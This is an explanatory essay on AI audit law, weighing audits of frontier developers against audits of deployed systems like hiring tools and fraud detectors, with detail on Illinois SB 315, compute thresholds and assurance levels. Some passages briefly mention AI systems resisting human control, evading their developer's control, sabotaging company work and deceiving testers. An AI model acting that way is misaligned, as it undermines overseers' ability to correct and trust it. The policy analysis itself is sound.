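# Which AI systems should be audited: frontier models only, or the wider range of systems in use

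## What an AI audit is and what can trigger one

In an AI audit, a qualified party systematically checks whether claims about an AI system or company are true, or whether the system or company meets a standard. Other industries have long had similar checks, with accountants auditing company finances and inspectors auditing food producers, airlines and factories. *Auditing of AI* (2024) traces safety audits back to the Industrial Revolution in nineteenth-century Britain.

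Most outside checking of AI is still voluntary for the company, but that is starting to change in the United States. In September 2026 California created a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and systems, along with a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the Illinois law will require the largest companies that train them to have independent audits.

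A law that requires AI audits needs a trigger, the fact that makes an audit compulsory. Depending on the trigger, the duty may fall on a few companies or on every employer, hospital and benefits office that uses AI to make decisions about people.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

For example, a supermarket chain receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys software that scores each CV from 1 to 10. The seller built the software on a general chatbot model from a much larger company rather than training its own model.

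Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) are often treated as the same thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws clearer distinctions. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, such as counting how many men and how many women score above 7. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a seller's claim that women pass at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, a ratio familiar from US employment rules. An audit can include both, but it also has a defined scope, draws on records and interviews as well as tests, and ends in a conclusion that outsiders are supposed to be able to rely on.

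An audit also needs a standard to judge the system by, and people can disagree about which one to use. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool met a different test of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion first.

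Then there is the matter of who does the checking. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, set out the usual convention:

- A first-party audit is a company's audit of its own product, as when the seller's staff test the hiring tool.
- A second-party audit comes from a customer, or from someone the customer hires. The supermarket chain might test the tool before signing the contract.
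- A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body, usually working to standards that exist before the audit starts.

The word "ostensibly" matters because the company under audit often picks and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a seller of hiring software that controlled the publication of an audit it had commissioned from a consultancy. They also note that journalists, academics and non-profits who probe a system from outside do not conventionally count as auditors, even though they have uncovered some of the worst cases of algorithmic bias. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' self-assessments were the more mature practice at the time but were unlikely to be enough on their own.

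An audit's assurance level is how much confidence it gives. This depends on the auditor's access, the effort spent and how little the auditor takes on trust, so two third-party audits of the same tool can deserve very different amounts of trust. With "black-box" access, an auditor of a CV-screening tool can submit CVs and read the scores but see nothing inside. "White-box" access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal numbers and its training data. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for frontier AI. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

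### Model and system, developer and deployer

An audit of the chatbot model does not cover the hiring tool, or vice versa. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) studied 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. For today's neural networks, they define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (how those numbers are arranged), and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, a recital to the EU's AI Act, in the *AI Act Documents* collection, describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own.

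A deployed system is wider still, because it includes the software, data, instructions and people around the model in actual use. In the hiring example, these are the seller's written instructions to the model, the job description, the recruiters and the cut-off score the supermarket chooses.

The cut-off alone can decide whether the tool discriminates. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. With a cut-off of 5, the tool passes 600 men and 540 women, so women pass at 90% of the men's rate, well above four-fifths. The chain then gets a flood of applicants and raises the cut-off to 8. Now 200 men and 130 women pass, and the ratio drops to 65%, although the model and the scores have not changed. These numbers are invented, but this can easily happen in practice, and no test of the chatbot model before its release could have revealed it. Vadlamani and colleagues give further reasons why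 systems behave differently in use than in tests: the incoming data drift, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned.

Three organisations share responsibility for this tool. The company that trained the chatbot model is its developer, and the supermarket chain, which uses the system, is the deployer. The seller between them is what the AI Act calls a "downstream provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a provider that integrates a model into an AI system, whether the model is its own or another company's. "Upstream" refers to the developer of the underlying model, and "downstream" to everyone who builds on it, uses it or is affected by it.

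A Chinese court has already had to choose between these layers. Sun and colleagues describe the case, in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour.

The word "frontier" applies only to the upstream end. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best current performance, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Each law sets its own cutoff for what counts as frontier. Brundage and colleagues include models up to one year behind the state of the art and exclude companies that integrate someone else's model without significantly extending what it can do. Under that definition, a frontier audit would cover the chatbot company but not the other two.

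### Training compute

Many laws identify powerful models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large quantities. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting its parameters, and every adjustment requires operations.

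Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which chips perform them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely run at full speed.

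A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties for models above 10^26 FLOP. A legislature could also require a third-party audit above either threshold.

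By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch estimated the training compute of 25 of the 33, and only two of those exceeded 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated training compute of about twice the EU threshold.

Nothing the seller or the supermarket does changes this figure much. The seller might train the chatbot model further on past applications, which is called fine-tuning, but Heim and Koessler estimate that this usually adds around 1% to the original compute.

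### The possible triggers

Compute is one trigger among several. The hiring example shows how differently they distribute the duty.

| Trigger | What makes the audit compulsory | Whom it reaches in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The training run exceeds a set number of FLOP | The chatbot company |
| Capability | Tests show that the model can do certain things, such as match the best models or carry out cyberattacks | The chatbot company, once someone has run the tests |
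| Company revenue | Yearly income exceeds a set sum | The chatbot company, and the chain too if the law covers deployers |
| Number of users | The product has more than a set number of users | The chatbot company, and perhaps the seller of a very popular tool |
| High-stakes use | The system helps to decide on jobs, credit, health, benefits, policing and the like | The seller, the chain or both |
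| Incident | Someone reports a serious harm or malfunction | Whichever company's system was involved, after the event |

Some triggers can also be checked earlier than others. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but capability tests need a trained model, and user numbers exist only after release. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter largely because it can be estimated so early, though they concede that it is a crude proxy for risk. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability in principle because it relates more directly to danger. They accept, however, that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are more common in regulation because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

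Whether an event triggers an incident-based audit depends on how "incident" is defined. The European Commission's page defines a serious incident as a malfunction or event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore qualify under the last category, even without physical damage.

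Any audit trigger will miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones. Lowering a compute threshold catches more of both, and raising it catches fewer. Brundage and colleagues mention that needless audits could do harm, since small startups might drop a product if they cannot manage even a light audit. They also mention that models trained on particular kinds of data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks, so a trigger based on general capability would miss them.

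They also count weakly audited systems as missed cases, which complicates the hiring example. An auditor might thoroughly test whether the chatbot company's model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, while nobody checks pass rates in the supermarket's recruitment. The model would then have been audited, but the hiring tool would still be a missed case for anyone worried about discrimination.

### Two traditions and the dispute between them

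The first AI audits tested for bias. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, connect them to experiments that social scientists used for decades to measure discrimination in housing and employment. Researchers and journalists applied the same approach to software for facial recognition, hiring, credit and criminal justice, usually without the companies' cooperation. In one well-known case, recounted by Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST had tested facial recognition products for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

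Safety testing of frontier models grew after chatbots came into wide public use in 2022. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for deception or for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes before release. They generally depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred full-time staff were dedicated to this work.

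Supporters of limiting compulsory audits to frontier developers argue that a great many products may run on one upstream model, and they point to catastrophic risk, which in the US state laws means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Critics answer that people are mostly harmed by ordinary systems in use, and that the duty to be audited should depend on how a system is used. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar complaint in 2024 when he vetoed California's SB 1047, an earlier frontier safety bill. The two positions partly overlap. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want both frontier audits and checks on particular high-risk uses, and they argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

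Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether compute, capability or revenue thresholds identify the dangerous models, and whether the harms recorded so far come from those models or from other systems. They also disagree about where a limited supply of auditors would prevent the most harm, given that the worst outcomes frontier audits are meant to prevent have not happened and so do not appear in any record. Another dispute is whether audits of deployed systems have changed how those systems affect people in the places that already require them.

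## The case for auditing only frontier developers

The case for limiting compulsory audits to frontier developers starts from the difference in how much harm AI systems can do. A biased hiring tool can unfairly deny thousands of people a job, but it can't help anyone build a biological weapon. If only the most capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, then governments should send the few qualified auditors to the companies that train those models before anything goes wrong.

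Brundage and 47 co-authors set out a detailed version of this argument in January 2026, though they do not all endorse every claim in the paper. Several work for organisations that already test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers could gain from a law that requires it. Six months later, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

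### Why start at the frontier

The argument rests mainly on the claim that only the most capable models could cause the worst harms. Brundage and colleagues expect the companies closest to the state of the art to build the riskiest systems first. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who led the Illinois bill, shares the concern. She said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the law was about putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

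This claim holds even if ordinary systems do some harm, as long as they can't cause deaths or damage on the same scale. Brundage and colleagues say only that people might want extra scrutiny of the most capable systems to the extent that they believe risk rises with capability. There is separate evidence on whether risk does rise with capability and on whether training compute is a good way to find the dangerous models.

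Supporters also have a reason to act before that evidence is conclusive. Many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues give the example of medicines, which needed approval before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. If a regulator discovers a discriminatory hiring tool after a year, it can order changes and the people who lost out can seek compensation, but such remedies would do little after a pandemic.

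A related claim is that new capabilities are the least understood. Social scientists have measured discrimination in hiring for decades, so an auditor of a hiring tool knows roughly what to look for. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that can do something no earlier model could. Brundage and colleagues add that lessons from frontier models also apply to less capable models, which may pose the same risks later.

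Developers may use these new models internally for months before release, and some are never released. While a model is used only internally, it has no outside customers to complain about it and no deployers to audit. An audit requirement triggered by user numbers would miss it, and one triggered by high-stakes use probably would too, but an audit of the developer could cover it. This is a strong practical reason to audit developers as well as products.

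Another argument for auditing only frontier developers is efficiency. If 5,000 companies build products on one chatbot model, and a certain kind of request makes the model reveal private data, the developer can fix the fault once for everyone. Otherwise, each company would have to find the fault and work around it. Brundage and colleagues call upstream improvements "highly leveraged" for this reason. They add that customers and insurers could rely on one shared audit of the model instead of each trying to assess it.

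There is some evidence that developers fix problems upstream. Government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. These cases don't show how much harm the fixes prevented downstream, and some faults, such as the supermarket's cut-off score, can't be fixed upstream. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that safe components can add up to an unsafe product, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of a system that chains many actions together.

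Limiting audits to the frontier also spares small companies the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that even their lightest audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 15% to 30% for a startup that brings in $2 million. These estimates are for frontier audits, though, and checking a hiring tool's pass rates could be much cheaper.

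Finally, few people can do this work. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. They think auditors could probably cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the highest. They also worry that requiring more audits than auditors can handle would encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones. This shortage is a weaker argument against auditing hiring tools if those audits would not need the same experts.

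Brundage and colleagues argue for compulsory audits on the grounds that voluntary ones put careful companies at a disadvantage. Those companies pay for an audit while competitors skip it, and the public remains exposed to the least careful company in the industry.

### What a frontier audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues apply their one-year cutoff to scores on a broad set of capability tests. Suppose the best overall score was 60 a year ago and is 80 today. Any general-purpose model that scores at least 60 is then a frontier model, whatever its training compute. A model that scores 55 falls outside the definition, even if millions of people still use it.

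Companies that build on someone else's model count only if they significantly extend what it can do, by training it further or adding major features such as the ability to use tools. The seller of the hiring tool might therefore count if it made the chatbot much more capable.

Most of the proposal concerns models whose parameters the developer keeps private. Models that anyone can download raise different problems, partly because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

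The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud and sexual images made without consent.
- Unintended behaviour includes an AI agent that permanently deletes important files, or a system that resists human control.
- Information security covers the theft of models or user data, and sabotage of the models.
- "Emergent social phenomena" is a looser category for harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm.

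This list goes well beyond mass casualties. Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found that it covered every incident except those that caused no very significant harm and those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars. Because they set aside the non-frontier cases, the comparison tested their categories but is little evidence of how much of the recorded harm comes from frontier models.

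They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer usually has many models, including internal research models and versions with different safeguards for particular customers. An audit could correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in time, access and cost:

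| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish | Rough cost | Readiness (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | There are no glaring problems in the system tested, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, company records and staff interviews | The company followed its stated practices in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
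| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | There is no major concealment or corner-cutting, short of very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The findings hold even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

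They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company could count as "leading" if, for example, it has produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

At the first level, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value and would not detect intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues accept that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. One of the first examples, they say, is METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. A law that required every frontier developer to have an audit could therefore still leave outsiders with little protection against a dishonest developer.

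Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy other companies' models from their proposal because they think developers control the systems' basic capabilities and behaviour. That is a reason to audit developers but a weak reason to exempt deployers from all scrutiny, and they don't use it to argue for that. They want frontier audits alongside rules for particular sectors and assessments of how systems behave in high-risk settings. They also recommend especially strong audit requirements when governments buy AI for fields such as health and defence, which would tie those requirements to how the AI is used.

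Even committed supporters of frontier audits may not want them to be the whole of AI policy. A narrower position is easier to defend: frontier developers should be the first companies to face a general audit requirement.

### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The statute is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses two thresholds together to decide who needs an audit:

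- The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run.
- The company and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered by the Illinois law. A smaller company that crosses only the compute threshold must publish basic information about its models and report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't need an audit. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue but no model above the compute threshold has no duties under the law.

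The risks at issue are also narrower than those in Brundage and colleagues' proposal. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. Neither a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 100,000 people nor a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in many separate conversations would meet this definition.

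From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and decides whether to release them. It must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois statute requires an audit of the company's compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. Some descriptions make it sound like a test of the models, such as the reference to "safety audits of frontier AI models" in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company's framework commits it to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards above a certain score, the auditor would check whether the company ran the test and followed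 its rule. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the test, and it lets the company choose the score.

Such an audit could still find many problems. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, describe any material departures from the requirements and recommend improvements. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. But the Illinois General Assembly didn't specify what level of assurance the audit must provide. It asked for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still immature for frontier AI, so the depth of the first audits may depend heavily on the auditors.

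The law also lets the company choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again could still feel pressure to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement can turn audits into "rubber stamping" and suggest researching alternatives, such as payment by insurers or from a regulator-managed fund.

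Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois General Assembly allows the company to keep these redactions even when state officials ask for access to the report.

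A company that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost about as much as the maximum first fine. For companies of this size, the fine is probably a weaker incentive than the publicity and the risk of a lawsuit from the attorney general.

The statute leaves room for other kinds of AI regulation. It bars local governments from regulating frontier models, but that clause does not mention hiring software or other deployed systems, and companies' duties under other laws remain in force. It also allows a developer to comply through a federal regime instead, if the state agency finds that regime's requirements substantially equivalent, including independent audits.

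### California, New York and the EU

Illinois built on two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws' definitions and thresholds as closely matched. The main difference is the audit, which, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), has "no analog in California or New York law".

Under the California and New York laws, developers generally assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The public and the state can then compare a company's conduct with its published commitments, but no independent auditor has to examine its internal records. John Bailey of AEI, a think tank in Washington, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules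 can.

Brundage and colleagues think that disclosure alone is not enough, partly because companies have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US regulators had delegated so much of their work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management. The comparison supports checks by someone outside the company, but it doesn't show whether an auditor whom the company pays would be independent enough.

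The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies with it is presumed to conform with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues report that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not.

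An external evaluation under the EU code and an Illinois audit could reach different conclusions about the same company, because the evaluation tests the model and the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. A model could give dangerous help with cyberattacks even though its developer followed every procedure, or be harmless even though its developer ignored its own release rules. The code also covers a wider range of risks than SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, it fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the two state laws cover only in part, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence, which the state laws leave out.

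## The case for auditing deployed systems wherever they can do harm

Many critics of the Illinois law's focus on the company that trained a model would look first at the offices, hospitals and police stations where people use AI systems to make decisions about others. In their view, an employer that uses a small, cheap model to reject job applicants may need an audit more than a company whose huge model mostly drafts emails.

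The best-known statement of this view is Governor Newsom's September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, gives the bill's threshold as $100 million in training costs.

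Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would hold a large model to strict standards even for trivial tasks, but would set none for a small model that helped to run an electrical grid. He also warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

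### Two separate claims

Newsom combined the claim that small models may cause catastrophes with the claim that ordinary harms, such as unfair rejections for jobs or benefits, deserve audits in their own right. The two claims need different evidence.

If the first claim is true, legislators need a better way to find catastrophically dangerous models, such as also covering models trained on certain kinds of biological data. Even then, only a few developers might have to be audited, and the supermarket's hiring tool would still not be covered. Newsom offered no evidence for the claim in his message, writing only that such models "may emerge".

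Even if no small model could ever contribute to mass casualties, a benefits office using one could still cut off thousands of families by mistake. An audit requirement aimed at that problem has to depend on how people use a system. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) similarly point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that policies against algorithmic discrimination concern a different set of systems from policies on frontier models, so the two need different criteria for whom they cover.

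The second claim is the stronger basis for auditing deployed systems, because nobody has to predict a new kind of disaster to accept it.

### Why the use matters

As an invented example, suppose a company sells a fraud detector that catches every cheat and wrongly flags 2% of honest people. A benefits office runs it on 200,000 claimants, of whom 1% are cheating. The detector flags 2,000 cheats and 3,960 honest people, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are honest.

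A second office also has 200,000 claimants, but 20% of them are cheating. The detector flags 40,000 cheats and 3,200 honest people, so only about 7% of its accusations are false. Both offices use the same model with the same error rate, so an auditor who tested it only at the seller's premises would not see the difference in the share of false accusations.

The harm also depends on what the office does after the system flags a household. If it stops payments immediately, thousands of honest households lose their income, but if a caseworker checks each file first, most of them may never notice that they were flagged.

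Safety engineers are used to assessing systems in the settings where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Most work on frontier models is "upstream" safety, in which researchers examine whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

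Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the argument further in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will be used. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. The text looks like any other work email, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

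Their example of biological weapons is more contentious. They argued that the dangerous information was already online, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. They wrote this in early 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so the claim that a model adds little needs new evidence. Their point about context holds up better, because a model asked about growing cells can't reliably tell a student from an attacker.

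This argument gives only limited direct support to audits of deployers, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, and a phisher would not agree to an audit. They proposed better email scanners and lists of dangerous links to counter phishing. They thought their argument also applied to bias and accidents, but less strongly. They accepted that developers should train models to refuse some requests outright, such as those for child sexual abuse material. They also recommended something close to one part of a frontier audit, in which third parties test what attackers could do with the most advanced models, to give early warning of new threats.

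Others reject the claim about models more directly. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes the moderate case that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued after the veto that rules about use could not prevent a catastrophe. He reasoned that people can quickly put a sufficiently capable general model to almost any use, and that nobody can take the model back once its developer has let anyone download it.

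Mowshowitz's argument is persuasive for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because a single malicious user might be enough to cause harm. It is much less persuasive for the benefits office, because a regulator can find the office, inspect it and order it to change its procedures.

Someone can also accept the argument from context and still want rules for frontier developers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, calls AI safety "a fundamentally sociotechnical problem", meaning it involves people and institutions as well as software. In its April 2025 comments on a draft of the California report, CDT used this point to ask for more disclosure from developers, including how they decide a model is safe enough to release. It also welcomed the report's discussion of other thresholds alongside compute.

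### The people on the receiving end

Raji and colleagues list biased systems that outsiders had uncovered by 2022, not only in hiring and criminal justice but also in tenant screening, child welfare, immigration, education and public health. Predictive systems like these generally need a tiny fraction of the compute required to exceed any current legal threshold. The list predates GPT-4, though, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the largest models do now.

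The people harmed in such cases are often not the customers. A company that sells a prediction tool to a police force has every reason to satisfy the police, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something quite different. Raji and colleagues argue that companies' internal audits also tend to overlook the people affected, because they focus on what worries regulators and customers.

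These people can also find it hard to complain. A rejected tenant may not know that software played any part in the decision, since organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms. Raji and colleagues add that even communities that notice a problem often struggle to describe it or find concrete evidence.

An audit requirement that waits for an incident report will miss harms that nobody reports. Raji and colleagues cite research on the "311" lines that US residents use to report problems to their city, which found that people in low-income and minority communities were less likely to complain about the condition of their streets. The evidence is mixed, though. Early complaints to the US consumer finance regulator came, if anything, disproportionately from minority neighbourhoods, and complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. Complaints can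 clearly help a regulator decide where to look, but they will probably miss harms that the victims can't see. That is a good reason to require audits based on how a system is used, without waiting for a complaint.

It is not a reason to ignore frontier developers, since the victims of a future catastrophe can't complain in advance either.

Some organisations that share these concerns about power doubt that audits will address them. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, argued in 2023 that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. Myers West of the institute warned that "under-resourced third parties" would have to police multibillion-dollar companies. A legal duty could ease this problem if it made deployers pay for the audit and give auditors access to their records.

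The AI Now Institute's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that audits usually check how well a system performs its task and can draw attention away from whether anyone should use it for that task at all. A very accurate tool for an unjust purpose might pass. The institute contrasts broadly scoped audits with inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company broke a clear rule, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms.

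### False comfort

The worry that attention to the largest models would mislead the public predates Newsom. After the UK government's summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, complained in an opinion piece that the policy discussion increasingly looked like "safety washing".

Frontier audits could give false comfort in at least two ways. Legislators might feel that they had dealt with AI and lose interest in hiring software or benefit-fraud scores. A customer might also take a clean audit of the underlying model as a guarantee of the product built on it. The supermarket chain could easily make this mistake if the seller advertised its tool as "powered by an independently audited model".

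Companies have stretched audit results before. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with how the company had obtained its photographs of faces, which had led to legal action in several places.

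But Clearview's product was itself a deployed system. The case is a warning about narrow audits of any kind, including the ones these critics want. An audit of a hiring tool's pass rates could reassure people in the same way, even if the tool's scores were unrelated to job performance.

California's legislators have not lost interest so far. They enacted a frontier law in 2025 and then several laws on AI in the workplace in 2026. Newsom's warning is a good reason to make auditors state prominently what they did not examine, and perhaps to require other audits too, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without audits of frontier developers.

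### The reply from existing law

A common objection to new audit requirements is that the harms are often illegal already. An employer that discriminates is breaking the law whether a manager or software made the decision, and consumer and product rules don't generally exempt AI. According to Raji and colleagues, the US Departments of Justice and of Housing and Urban Development have also audited for discrimination for decades, and the Food and Drug Administration already approves medical devices that use AI.

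*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives this objection some support. It concludes that governments don't necessarily need AI-specific powers to address AI harms, and that reviewing existing powers could show where the gaps are.

But a legal prohibition doesn't reveal who is breaking it. A woman whom the supermarket's tool unfairly scores at 7 sees only a rejection email. She would need the other applicants' results to spot a pattern, and only the chain or the seller has them. An audit could produce that evidence even if she suspected nothing.

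The agencies' checks can also be shallow. Raji and colleagues found that the Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks for AI medical devices, which were based on limited past data. Existing law already covered Facebook's job and housing advertisements, but they describe how it took repeated audits to show that the company was still discriminating against minority users after it had said it would stop.

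Existing law is still very useful for deciding what an auditor should check. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing the question "Is there bias?" with a more precise one, such as whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act. The auditor would then have a standard that legislators and courts have already worked out. The objection therefore seems stronger against a new, general "AI audit" than against audits of compliance with a specific law. A new requirement would also add little where a capable regulator already inspects thoroughly.

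### Where "deployed AI" ends

A frontier law can have fairly clear boundaries, because a company knows its revenue and whether it has trained a model above the compute threshold. But "AI in use" could cover anything from a tool that recommends dismissing employees to a spreadsheet that draws up a café's staff rota.

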